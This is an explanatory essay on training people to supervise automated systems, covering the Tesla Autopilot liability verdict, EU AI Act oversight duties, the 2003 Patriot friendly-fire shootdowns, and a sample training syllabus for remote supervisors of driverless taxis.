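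In the three months he had owned the car, McGee had received 23 "strikeouts", in which Autopilot shut off because he wasn't paying attention. He often pulled over, shifted into park and back into drive, and resumed using Autopilot. On the day of the crash, he had already had one strikeout and was one chime away from another. Tesla recorded this misuse but gave him no further training and did not significantly restrict his use of the system.

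Tesla argued that McGee alone caused the crash. McGee had admitted knowing that the car was not self-driving, that it would not stop for signs, and that driving safely was his job. But he also testified that he thought of Autopilot as a "copilot" that would avoid crashes and stop for a parked car. Bloom ruled that a driver can know that he is responsible without understanding what the car will fail to do.

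The same distinction matters for training records. A signed statement that the operator must stay alert at all times proves that the operator knew their duty, but it is poor evidence that they understood how the automation behaved. A test in which the operator had to say whether the car would brake for a parked truck across its path would be better evidence of that understanding, whichever side the result helped.

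Training was also part of the design claim. Bloom found enough evidence for a jury to conclude that it was unreasonably dangerous to let people use Autopilot on unsuitable roads and "without any training". This doesn't contradict *Glorvigen*, because Florida and Minnesota have separate laws. A maker may have no general duty to train its customers, but a jury can still consider whether a product is safe to give to untrained people.

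Alan Moore, an expert for the victims, listed several changes that he thought would have prevented the crash. Tesla could have blocked Autopilot on unsuitable roads, locked McGee out of its steering function for a week after three strikeouts, or given him a short lesson after each strikeout explaining why the system had shut off. The lesson looks like the weakest of these because, unlike a lockout, it would have worked only if McGee learned from it. He had already received 23 strong hints that he was doing something wrong and had found a way around them.

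In August 2025, the jury found McGee 67% responsible and Tesla 33%, as Marquette University Law School's *Jury Awards $242 Million in First Verdict Against Tesla* (2025) reports. McGee was not a defendant, because the victims had sued him separately and settled, according to Fortune (2025). Claims Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026) gives the sums that Tesla has to pay:

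| Damages | Amount |
|---|---|
| Compensation for Benavides Leon's estate | $19.5 million |
| Compensation for Angulo | $23.1 million |
| Punitive damages | $200 million |
| Total | $242.6 million |

The $42.6 million in compensation is Tesla's 33% share of a total of about $129 million. Tesla faces such a large bill for a third of the responsibility because punitive damages, which are meant to punish a defendant, come on top of compensation.

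Bloom upheld the verdict in February 2026, and Tesla appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, the region's federal appeals court. In July, Florida's attorney general, joined by those of Alabama and Georgia, asked the court to throw out the judgment or at least cut the punitive damages to three times the compensation, according to Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla's $243M Autopilot crash verdict*. That would leave about $128 million in punitive damages. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026), which supports Tesla, still listed the appeal as pending on its case page in August 2026.

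If Tesla had made McGee take an hour's course and pass a test showing he knew that Autopilot might not stop for a parked car, the claim about warnings would have been much weaker. Stempel (2025) reports that this claim survived partly because drivers might have trouble finding information about the risks in a manual on the car's touchscreen. The jury might also have given McGee more than 67% of the responsibility. But Tesla would still have had to explain why its car let him use Autopilot on a type of road that its own manual excluded.

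### The European rules on AI training

European Union law deals with training for AI more directly. The AI Act, adopted in 2024, gives different duties to the companies that make AI systems ("providers") and the organisations that use them in their work ("deployers"). Articles 14 and 26 apply only to high-risk systems.

| Article | Who has the duty | What the 2024 text requires |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | Makers and organisations that use AI | Do their best to ensure that staff who work with AI know enough about it |
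| 14 | Makers of high-risk systems | Design the system so that people can oversee it effectively |
| 26 | Organisations that use high-risk systems | Choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority, and support them |

Under Article 14, overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, override it and stop it. They must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, which the article names. Awareness alone is a modest goal, since the students Skitka tested still made many errors after hearing about the bias.

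Article 26 is unusual in requiring authority and support as well as training. A hospital that trains a radiologist well but forbids them to overrule the AI would not meet the requirement.

Article 4 has applied since 2 February 2025. It sets no syllabus, test or number of hours. What staff need to learn depends on what they already know and how they will use the system. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed replacing this duty with one requiring governments and the Commission to encourage AI literacy, so a company should check the current wording before relying on the 2024 text.

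The Commission also proposed delaying the rules for high-risk systems, most of which were due to apply from 2 August 2026. In May 2026, negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states provisionally agreed to apply them from 2 December 2027 for a list of high-risk uses that includes recruitment, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. On that timetable, Articles 14 and 26 do not yet bind anyone in December 2026.

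### The Product Liability Directive

The AI Act mainly relies on regulators and fines. The new Product Liability Directive, also adopted in 2024, covers compensation for injured people. It applies to products that go on the market after 9 December 2026, while older ones stay under a directive from 1985. Member states must write the new rules into their own laws, so some details will differ between countries.

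The directive explicitly treats software, including AI, as a product. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts must consider both the instructions and how people can reasonably be expected to use the product. The preamble counts some misuse as expected use, such as when someone loses concentration while using a machine. It also states that warnings can't make an otherwise defective product safe, which is close to the American rule in comment l.

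Under the directive, unlike Florida law, an operator's carelessness does not reduce what the maker owes to someone else who is injured. Suppose a defective AI system and a careless radiologist both miss a tumour, and the patient suffers €900,000 of harm. The patient can claim the full amount from the maker, which can then try to recover part of it from the hospital under national law. But a court can reduce the compensation if the injured person was careless, so a factory worker hurt by a defective robot might receive less if they had ignored their training.

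A maker also can't use a contract to limit what it owes an injured person under the directive. Even if it had every radiologist sign a form accepting full responsibility for the AI's mistakes, the patient's claim against it would stay the same.

### The employer's duty to train and the maker's duty to design

One company can have both duties, as Uber did when it designed the system in its test cars and employed the person supervising it. More often, an airline or hospital buys a machine and trains its own staff, sometimes using a course supplied by the maker. After an accident, the maker and the buyer can each say that the other should have done more.

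The two duties cover different failures. The maker has failed if an AI system has no usable way to reject its recommendation, and training staff cannot add one. Even if the design is excellent and includes a clear override, the hospital has failed if it assigns the system to a trainee who has never used it. In Martinez's workshop, a lesson on using the mounting machine would not have made up for the employer's failure to supply a working one or for Goodrich's use of a weaker bead.

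The Product Liability Directive partly reflects this division. A court presumes a product defective if it breaks a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent the kind of harm that occurred. Once Article 14 applies, a maker that ignores it could probably face that presumption. A hospital that breaks Article 26 by using untrained overseers may face a fine or a negligence claim, but its breach does not make the product defective.

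Training records can also work against the employer. In many countries, including the United States, an employer generally has to pay for harm that its employees carelessly cause at work. A hospital that uses an attendance list to prove that its doctor knew better may therefore strengthen the patient's case against the hospital. The list is more useful against a claim that the hospital failed to train the doctor, or in a dispute with the maker over how much each should pay. It can also protect the hospital's reputation, even when the hospital still has to pay.

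### Foreseeable lapses and shared fault

The main argument for holding makers responsible for operators' mistakes is that makers can foresee them. If one driver in a thousand looks away at a dangerous moment each day, a company with 100,000 cars on the road can expect about 100 such lapses a day, even though nobody can predict which drivers will have them. The company has time to plan for these lapses, while a driver can resolve to pay attention and still fail. The victims' lawyers in *Benavides* argued that makers have a duty to guard against carelessness they can foresee. That argument was unusually strong because Tesla had recorded 23 strikeouts for this particular driver and so could foresee the driver's carelessness.

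Tesla correctly pointed out that McGee was better able than the company to avoid the crash in the last five seconds, which supports giving him a large share of the responsibility. But for the three months before that, Tesla had been better able than anyone to stop him using Autopilot in this way.

Dividing fault between makers and operators should, in theory, encourage both to be careful. Operators might take less care if makers had to pay for every accident, and makers would have little reason to improve their designs if operators bore all the blame. Florida courts often say that a maker is not an insurer against every injury its product causes.

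Liability probably deters operators less than the theory suggests. A driver who isn't deterred by the risk of dying is unlikely to be deterred by the share of fault a jury might assign years later. The prospect of blame can influence a deliberate choice, but it does little to stop someone's attention from drifting. Companies should respond more, because they make most of their important decisions deliberately and have time to consider the cost. The same applies to employers setting shift lengths.

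Business groups argue that verdicts like the one against Tesla might lead companies to leave out safety features. The *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026), filed with three other associations in Tesla's appeal, calls such verdicts an "innovation tax" and argues that a company that adds one safety feature could be punished for not adding more. The brief also argues that no car sold in 2019 would have prevented the crash, and that braking for hazards outside the lane can make a car stop for things that aren't there and cause a collision behind it.

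The point about braking is sound. Tesla's expert had also tested three other 2019 models at night, including runs at about 60 mph towards the side of a parked Tahoe, to show that the industry had not solved this problem. The comparison with other cars is a weaker reply to the claim that Tesla should have blocked Autopilot on unsuitable roads. The victims' lawyers said that General Motors already did this with its Super Cruise system. The Chamber replies that such restrictions were not standard in 2019, but a design can be feasible before it becomes standard. In the Martinez case, too, competitors' products helped show that a safer design was available.

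Dividing fault also affects whether victims get paid. McGee's 67% of the compensation comes to about $86 million, far more than most drivers could pay. In Florida, victims generally bear the loss if a careless driver can't pay their share, while under the European directive the maker bears it.

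## What training for supervising automation must cover

George McGee knew his duty as a driver but still expected his Tesla to stop for a parked car. A course for supervisors must therefore teach them what the machine will do and give them practice at stepping in when it does something unexpected.

Instructors often start by teaching the controls, and some teach little else. Casner and Hutchins (2019), in *What Do We Tell the Drivers?*, use the history of the airline cockpit to work out what drivers of partly automated cars should learn. Airlines first dealt with automation by adding pages to the manual. The Boeing 727's manual had 342 pages in 1970, the Boeing 757's had about 1,500 in 1983, and the Airbus A320's now has roughly 2,700. No pilot could memorise that much, and the industry later began to teach pilots how automation works, how people behave around it and how it changes the job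 of flying.

Operators need to know button sequences, and beginners can learn them quickly. But a sequence works only if the machine is in the state it was written for. An operator who has learned only sequences has to learn how to handle other states on the job, possibly during an emergency.

### Eight subjects for a full course

Operators need to know how the automation works and where it fails, though in much less detail than an engineer does. In their own jet training, Casner and Hutchins had to draw diagrams of aircraft systems from memory, and they doubted that it helped them. They prefer knowledge that helps a person decide what to do next. For example, it helps a driver to know that a mattress on the roof can block the car's lane-keeping camera, and that a muddy puddle can disable the radar its cruise control uses.

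Hawley, Mares and Giammanco (2006), in *Training for Effective Human Supervisory Control of Air and Missile Defense Systems*, similarly want missile crews to learn how reliable the automation is, why it goes wrong and in which conditions. A single figure, such as 95% reliable, is much less useful, because an operator can't tell from it which of the next 20 recommendations to doubt. The researchers, who worked for the US Army, were not sure that even well-prepared operators could manage this.

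A course should also cover the machine's modes, especially mode changes the operator didn't request. A function in a modern car can be on, off or ready to switch on, and the car may move between these states on its own. For example, cruise control may require one minimum speed to switch on and then switch itself off at a different speed. A driver who pressed the right button can therefore be wrong a minute later about what the car is doing. Operators should learn to check the mode display after every change, including changes they didn't make.

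Nobody can pay attention for a whole shift, so instructors have to tell operators what to monitor and when. In 1988, an airline crew chatted before take-off and forgot to set the wing flaps. The alarm that should have warned them wasn't working, and 14 people died in the crash. Pilots should check the flaps at a fixed point in their preparations and treat the alarm as a backup. Drivers can also rely too much on an aid. Casner and Hutchins cite a study in which reversing cameras helped drivers avoid only stationary objects, and they worry that drivers who watch the screen will miss a child running in from the side.

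Operators also have to learn when to switch the automation off. Airlines gave "turn-it-off training" to pilots who trusted the automation over their own judgement. Casner and Hutchins suggest that drivers decide before a trip when they will and won't use each function. Automation makes people less attentive, so it can worsen a tired driver's fading attention, even though letting the car steer may seem wise to that driver. Operators can also intervene too much. In *Patriot Wars* (2017), the Army psychologist John Hawley points out that a missile crew that did so during a mass attack could be overwhelmed.

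Operators need to practice taking over from the automation, because people overestimate how well they will do it. Casner and Hutchins describe a study in which drivers using automated steering tended to move their feet away from the brake pedal, and sometimes put them under it. A trainer can correct that in a minute, but it takes much longer to teach drivers to work out what is happening before they choose between braking and steering.

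Operators must be able to do the underlying task manually, both to judge whether the machine is doing it well and to take over when needed. Hawley and colleagues ask whether beginners should learn on less automated equipment first, but leave the question open for researchers. Automation often filters what an operator sees, and a beginner who sees only the filtered version may never learn which signs matter.

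Teamwork matters wherever several people share the supervision. Airlines renamed the role of the pilot who isn't handling the controls from "pilot not flying" to "pilot monitoring", and taught techniques for it. Hawley and Mares (2007), in *Developing Effective Adaptive Missile Crews and Command and Control Teams*, cite research on Army helicopter and aeroplane crews in which coordination training worked about as well as keeping the same people together.

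Finally, operators need the authority to intervene without penalty. Instructors can explain this authority and let trainees practise using it, but only managers can grant it. If a company reprimands operators for stopping a vehicle when the stop turns out to be unnecessary, others will learn to wait until they are certain, which may be too late. The protection should cover honest mistakes but need not cover deliberate misuse.

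### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

Patriot is the US Army's main system for shooting down aircraft and missiles. It needs an operator's authorisation to fire in semi-automatic mode, but in automatic mode it fires unless an operator stops it.

An engineer at the manufacturer once told Hawley that the designers of automatic mode had adapted its logic from Safeguard, a system for destroying nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Patriot works in lower and more crowded airspace, where it is much easier to mistake one object for another. When Patriot was introduced in 1984, the Army's guidance advised against using automatic mode. But in the 1991 Gulf War, crews used it against Iraqi Scud missiles, which approach too fast for a person to manage every step. The Army came out of the war very confident in it. Hawley warned of the dangers in a 1992 paper, but the warning had no effect.

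During the invasion of Iraq in March and April 2003, Patriot missile crews shot down two friendly aircraft and killed three airmen. Patriot's computer classified the first aircraft, a British Tornado, as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radar. The rules allowed the crew to fire in self-defence, and they had less than ten seconds to decide.

Commanders then wanted targets double-checked before crews fired at anything else, so they had crews keep their launchers on standby. The system could stay in automatic mode, but it couldn't fire until somebody returned a launcher to "ready".

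This precaution made the second accident possible. Radio interference produced a false track, which the computer classified as a ballistic missile. The tactical director at battalion headquarters ordered crews to bring their launchers to ready. He meant them to prepare, but the system was in automatic mode, so the first available launcher fired. According to Hawley, the interceptor searched for a ballistic missile, found none, and locked on to a US Navy F/A-18 that happened to be there.

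An Army board of inquiry recommended a reprimand for the tactical director, on the grounds that he had enough evidence to abort the missile in flight. Hawley thought this was hindsight. He writes that the director either didn't know the units were in automatic mode or forgot what "ready" would do in that mode.

A lesson on modes might have saved the F/A-18. An on-screen message that a launcher would fire as soon as it was ready might also have saved it, without relying on the director's memory.

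### What the 18% figure counts

Hawley (2007), in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, explains how the Army arrived at the often-cited 18% friendly-fire rate for Patriot in 2003. (MANPRINT is the Army's programme for fitting equipment and soldiers to each other.) US Patriot units engaged 11 targets in the combat phase of the invasion of Iraq. They successfully engaged nine ballistic missiles, and the other two targets, or 18% of the total, were friendly aircraft.

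The 18% is therefore a share of engagements. The share of tracked friendly aircraft that Patriot fired at would have been far smaller. The figure also leaves out Patriot units from other countries. With only 11 engagements, the underlying rate is very uncertain, and anything from about 2% to 52% would be statistically compatible with the result.

The 18% figure understates the problem for aircraft. All nine successful engagements were against missiles, so every aircraft that US Patriot units shot down was friendly.

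### How the crews had been trained

The board of inquiry criticised training that emphasised "rote drills" over high-level judgement. Crews learned to fight an air battle much as they learned to pack up and move the equipment, as a routine to perform quickly and correctly. Hawley quotes the prevailing attitude as "Reacting quickly, engaging early, and trusting the system without question."

A series of operational tests showed that the Army's Patriot missile system sometimes misclassified what it tracked, but the operators' training never covered this. After 1991, the Army also shortened the training and assigned less experienced people to the crews.

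Hawley and colleagues compared the time that different organisations took to prepare people for similar work:

| Job | Time before full qualification |
|---|---|
| US Patriot officer | About 8 months |
| US Patriot enlisted operator | About 9 months |
| Israeli Patriot officer | At least 31 months |
| US air traffic controller for en route flights | 28 to 40 months |

More than half of the enlisted operators' classroom course covered maintenance. The Israeli figure includes time in junior posts, where trainees gain experience before they can take charge during an alert. Trainee controllers in the United States likewise spend two to three years as apprentices after four months at an academy.

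The comparison shows that the American course was unusually short. It doesn't show how much a longer one would have helped, because the researchers didn't compare how often each group made mistakes. They also rely on a rule of thumb that a complex skill takes at least 5,000 hours of practice, though they acknowledge that others put it at 10,000, depending on what counts as an expert.

### Routine and adaptive expertise

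Hawley and Mares distinguish two levels of skill. Routine expertise lets a crew handle ordinary situations quickly and reliably. With adaptive expertise, the crew can also recognise when a situation isn't ordinary, stop following the drill and work out what to do.

A crew trained only in routine drills may do very well until something unexpected happens. It responds to a false track with the drill for a real one, and may perform it faultlessly. Its members may not know they lack anything, because they have passed every test. Soldiers told the researchers that the standard certificate for a new Patriot crew was a "learners permit", and Hawley and Mares warn commanders not to confuse a certified crew with a qualified one.

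Operators need routine expertise first, since people still looking for the right switch can't think about much else. In the battalion programme that Hawley and Mares use as a model, soldiers have 90 days to learn the basics, 180 to qualify as part of a crew, and 270 to complete the advanced stage. The simulated air battles become more intense at each stage. Hawley and Mares like this structure but think crews need to keep training well beyond 270 days.

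To build adaptive expertise, trainers have to use confusing scenarios without telling crews what is coming. After about three attempts at the same scenario, trainees recognise it and learn to beat the exercise. Replaying the two accidents of 2003 isn't enough, because crews might become excellent at spotting a Tornado jet that looks like a missile and still miss the next kind of error. Trainees also have to make mistakes and hear why they were mistakes.

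This fits the Delft experiment, in which pilots who had practised unpredictable failures coped better with a new one. But the advantage didn't measurably carry over to an unrelated fault, so "adaptive" may overstate what a short course can produce. Hawley and Mares expect adaptive skill to take years to develop.

### Which remedies concerned training

In October 2004, Hawley's team gave the Army two main recommendations. The first was to rethink the automation, the operators' role and the chain of command, and the second was to develop more expert crews. Only the second was mainly about training.

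| Remedy | Type | What had happened since |
|---|---|---|
| Teach crews to question the computer's classifications | Training | By 2017, instructors taught this with incidents like those of 2003 |
| Give operators much longer training | Training | By 2017, courses were not substantially longer |
| Keep operators in the job until they are experts | Command | By 2017, they still moved on too soon |
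| Move firing decisions from two people in a van to a better-informed battalion team | Command | The Army tested such a team in 2006, and by 2017 it had added oversight of firing decisions |
| Redesign the automation so that crews can follow and control an engagement | Design | New software corrected some faults, but similar incidents still occurred in tests |

The Air Force, which controls Patriot units in the field, responded most quickly. After the second accident, it barred them from firing without its specific permission, even in self-defence. No Patriot unit fired again in that campaign. But this restriction would have been dangerous if more ballistic missiles had come, because crews often have no time to ask permission.

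Hawley had warned the Army 11 years before the accidents, so he has reason to see them as confirmation of his warning. Outsiders can't check all of his account because the boards' reports are classified. Still, the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, also recommended more human control over engagements and training that includes surprises.

Training had changed only partly by 2017, when Graves, Blankenbeckler and Stallings reported in *Enhancing Fire Control Decision-Making with the Patriot Cognitive Skills Trainer* that most air defenders still learned more about the equipment than about making decisions. They built a desktop program that puts crews through a fictional air battle over the southeastern United States without simulating any secret features of Patriot. Soldiers who used it rated themselves significantly better in six of 11 areas. These ratings are encouraging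 for a cheap program, but soldiers can feel more capable without making better decisions, and the ratings don't show whether they would have held their fire in 2003.

### Matching automation, expertise and training

Patriot's automation became more complicated while its crews became less experienced and received shorter training. An inspector who looked at only one of these changes might have considered it acceptable.

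In *The Automation-by-Expertise-by-Training Interaction*, Strauch (2017) argues that automation, expertise and training should be considered together. Transport operators had made identical errors with automation in accidents across 30 years, which suggested to Strauch that the usual way of thinking about automation was inadequate. The paper draws on accident investigations, regulators' studies and research on how people use computers.

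In statistics, an interaction means that the effect of one factor depends on another. For example, an extra automatic mode may help an expert but confuse a beginner. A course that was long enough for last year's equipment can become too short when the manufacturer adds functions.

When an organisation accepts a new function, it should therefore decide who will use it and what they will need to learn. If it can't provide the extra training, it can assign more experienced people or leave the function out. The US Army had the information to make this choice in 2006, because its own evaluators had concluded that the new Patriot software required more of operators than the current training standard provided. Hawley complains that the request to release the software mostly ignored this problem.

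### What pilots learn and drivers don't

Casner and Hutchins point out that drivers of partly automated cars typically get only extra pages in the manual, as airline pilots first did. In *More not less driver training needed for semi-automated cars* (2020), the head of the RAC Foundation, a British motoring research charity, asked about reading such manuals, "when was the last time you met someone who'd done that?" But the foundation reported that hands-on training could help drivers take over safely.

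Surveys that Casner and Hutchins cite show how much drivers have to learn. For some functions, a fifth of drivers didn't know whether their car had them. In another survey, 70% believed they could already buy a fully autonomous car, and 11% would consider napping, reading a newspaper or watching a film while automated steering was on. Manufacturers add to the confusion by using similar names for different functions. "Lane keeping" can mean that the car steers, that it pushes the driver back into the lane, or that it only sounds a warning.

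Casner and Hutchins propose 26 things that every driver of a partly automated car should know at a minimum. Eleven concern the automation, such as how to tell which functions are on. Ten concern drivers themselves, including how quickly their attention fades. The other five concern the driver's new job of supervising the automation, including that the driver will probably be held responsible for whatever happens.

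The list is a sensible start, but its items serve different purposes. Drivers need to understand their own limits in any car, but they need to learn three meanings of "lane keeping" only because manufacturers haven't agreed on one. Telling drivers that they will be held responsible may make some of them more careful, but it doesn't teach them how to supervise the car. The list also covers only knowledge, and a driver could recite all of it without being able to take over.

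Casner and Hutchins cite airline safety as evidence that such training works. The US crash rate stayed level for years while automation spread, then fell in the late 1990s and early 2000s, as airlines began teaching crews about automation. The timing suggests that the training helped, but airlines were also adopting better systems for warning pilots of approaching terrain, and we can't separate the two effects from the crash rate alone.

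American schools cut back ordinary driving lessons after studies found that teenagers who took them crashed about as often as those who didn't. Casner and Hutchins reply that teenagers mostly crash because of aggression or alcohol, which lessons don't prevent, and that misunderstandings about automation are easier to correct. This is plausible, except for drivers who knowingly misuse the system.

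Regulators also had no proven course to copy. *Driver Training Research and Guidelines for Automated Vehicle Technology* (2019) noted that no established methods existed for training drivers to use these systems. Dealers offer some instruction, but a study cited by Casner and Hutchins found that its quality varied greatly. A buyer who gets a good lesson may also lend the car to a friend who has had none. Casner and Hutchins therefore want manufacturers to teach principles that apply to any make of car, as well as the controls on their own cars.

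### What people learn before supervising AI

Recent medical courses, such as the 20-hour one in Pakistan and the 2026 exercise for medical students, mostly teach how AI works and where it fails. The other subjects also apply to medicine. Doctors have to remain able to diagnose unaided, which is the underlying manual task. If a supplier updates the model overnight, its behaviour may change without any sign on the screen, much like an unannounced change of mode. A hospital penalises doctors for intervening if it asks them to justify their decision every time they disagree with the AI but never when they agree.

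Safety drivers, who sit in self-driving test cars, supervise AI more directly. *Opportunities and Challenges of Operating Semi-Autonomous Vehicles* describes Chu and colleagues' interviews with 26 of them. The drivers had developed their own ways of coping with faulty software, such as taking over early or braking before the car reached a place where it usually went wrong. They relied heavily on tips from each other.

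A company could collect these tips and teach them to every new driver, which would be better than leaving drivers to pick them up by chance. But each tip also reveals a fault in the car, and if drivers always brake before the fault occurs, the engineers may never see it in their data.

### A syllabus for a remote supervisor

Suppose a company runs driverless taxis in one city, and each supervisor in its control room looks after five cars. The cars avoid collisions by themselves, because a supervisor watching delayed video couldn't react in time. When a car's software can't resolve a situation, the car stops and sends the supervisor a request for help. The supervisor can approve a manoeuvre, command the car to pull over, or steer it at walking pace.

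Guidance from AVSC, an industry consortium on automated vehicle safety, covers the selection, training and oversight of test drivers who sit in the vehicle, including what they should do before and after a shift. A remote supervisor needs much of the same preparation, but has to handle several cars at once and can't feel or hear what they are doing.

| Lesson | Purpose | Test that would show it worked | Design change that would make it unnecessary |
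|---|---|---|---|
| Where the cars fail, such as at roadworks | Skill | The trainee watches 20 new clips and predicts whether the car will cope | Software that handles roadworks, which would remove that example but not the whole lesson |
| Changes of mode: a car that gets no answer for ten seconds resumes its route | Compensation | The trainee notices every such car during an hour of other work | The car waits for an answer |
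| Which car to check, and when | Skill and compensation | A car stops without raising an alert, and the trainee finds it within 30 seconds | A reliable alert for every unexplained stop |
| When to take cars out of service, for example in fog | Skill | The trainee decides in ten weather scenarios, and in half of them the right decision is to carry on | Cars that measure visibility and pull over by themselves |
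| Taking over: finding out what is around a car before moving it | Skill | Requests come without notice, and the trainee names every hazard before touching the controls | Cars that can always wait safely until staff arrive |
| Steering by delayed video | Skill and compensation | The trainee steers around cones while the delay varies, and does so again three months later | The supervisor draws a path and the car follows it |
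| Working with colleagues | Skill | At a change of shift, the trainee passes on every open problem while new ones come in | A shared list that updates itself, which would remove the memory work but not the need to talk |
| Stopping a car without asking permission | Skill | A manager urges the trainee to keep the cars moving, and the trainee still stops one that is in danger | Cars that recognise the same danger and stop |
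| The phone policy, with a signature | Liability | The signature proves only that the supervisor saw the rule, so managers have to observe ordinary shifts | Phone lockers at the door, and shifts short enough that nobody wants a distraction |

The tests matter more than the number of training hours. A state worried about a company's test drivers can ask for a summary of their training, as the AVSC document suggests, but a list of topics doesn't show how many trainees could find the stopped car.

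Passing all nine lessons wouldn't make someone ready to work alone. Hawley and colleagues warn that a trainee can meet the standard for every task and still be "clueless" about the job as a whole. The final examination should therefore be a full simulated shift in which several of these problems overlap. For example, a car might resume its route while the supervisor steers another and a colleague asks about a third.

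The company would start trainees on ordinary requests so they could learn the controls, then add surprises once they could handle a normal shift. An experienced supervisor would then sit beside each trainee during real work. The course would end when the trainee met the standard, so some would take longer than others and a few would never qualify.

Managers would also have to pass a test on the lesson about stopping cars. The company could test them by checking its records for supervisors who stopped a car for a good reason that turned out to be wrong. If any of them lost pay or received a warning for it, the lesson is false, and new supervisors will soon learn this from their colleagues.

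### Reporting trainees' errors to designers

Trainers see more of a machine's faults than almost anyone, because they watch one beginner after another make the same mistake. They usually respond by explaining the procedure again, but they should also report the mistake to the people who can change the machine.

Suppose 40 trainees take the lesson on cars that resume their route. The trainers could send the designers a report like this:

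| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Error | The supervisor believed that the car was still waiting, but it had resumed its route |
| What the screen showed | A small symbol turned from amber to green |
| Trainees who missed it before the lesson | 16 of 40 |
| Trainees who missed it after the lesson | 4 of 40 |
| Trainees who missed it after the lesson, with three cars asking for help at once | 14 of 40 |
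| Possible harm | The car enters a closed road where people are working |
| Change requested | The car waits for an answer |
| Reply due | 30 days, from the engineer in charge of the display |

The most important result is that trained supervisors still make the error almost as often as beginners on busy shifts, although training has nearly eliminated it on quiet ones.

Trainers also have to consider whether their teaching is causing the errors. If one instructor's trainees make nearly all of them, the company should look at how that instructor teaches the lesson. If the errors are spread across instructors and the trainees do well at everything else, the system's design is the more likely cause. Error reports should leave out trainees' names, since people will try to hide mistakes they expect to be held against them.

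The deadline is there because of what happened with Patriot. Hawley found that reviewers of earlier tests had often dismissed human errors as isolated training issues for someone to fix later, and that usually nobody did. Formal Army procedure required the programme manager to produce a "get well" plan for faults in equipment, and the evaluator checked on its progress. But the evaluator could only inform the responsible commands of faults in training, and they didn't have to reply.

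Calling an error a training problem took it off the equipment manager's list without adding it to anyone else's. A company can prevent this by giving each repeated error one owner in design and one in training, and keeping it open until both have responded. The designer may have a good reason to refuse a change, perhaps because a car that waits indefinitely would block an ambulance. The designer should then explain the refusal in writing and propose an alternative, such as a loud alert before the car moves, while the trainers keep the lesson in the course.

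Once the designers have made a change, the trainers should give the same busy-shift test to a new group who haven't had the lesson. The trainers can drop the lesson if only one of 40 now misses the car, but should send the report back to the designers if 12 still miss it.
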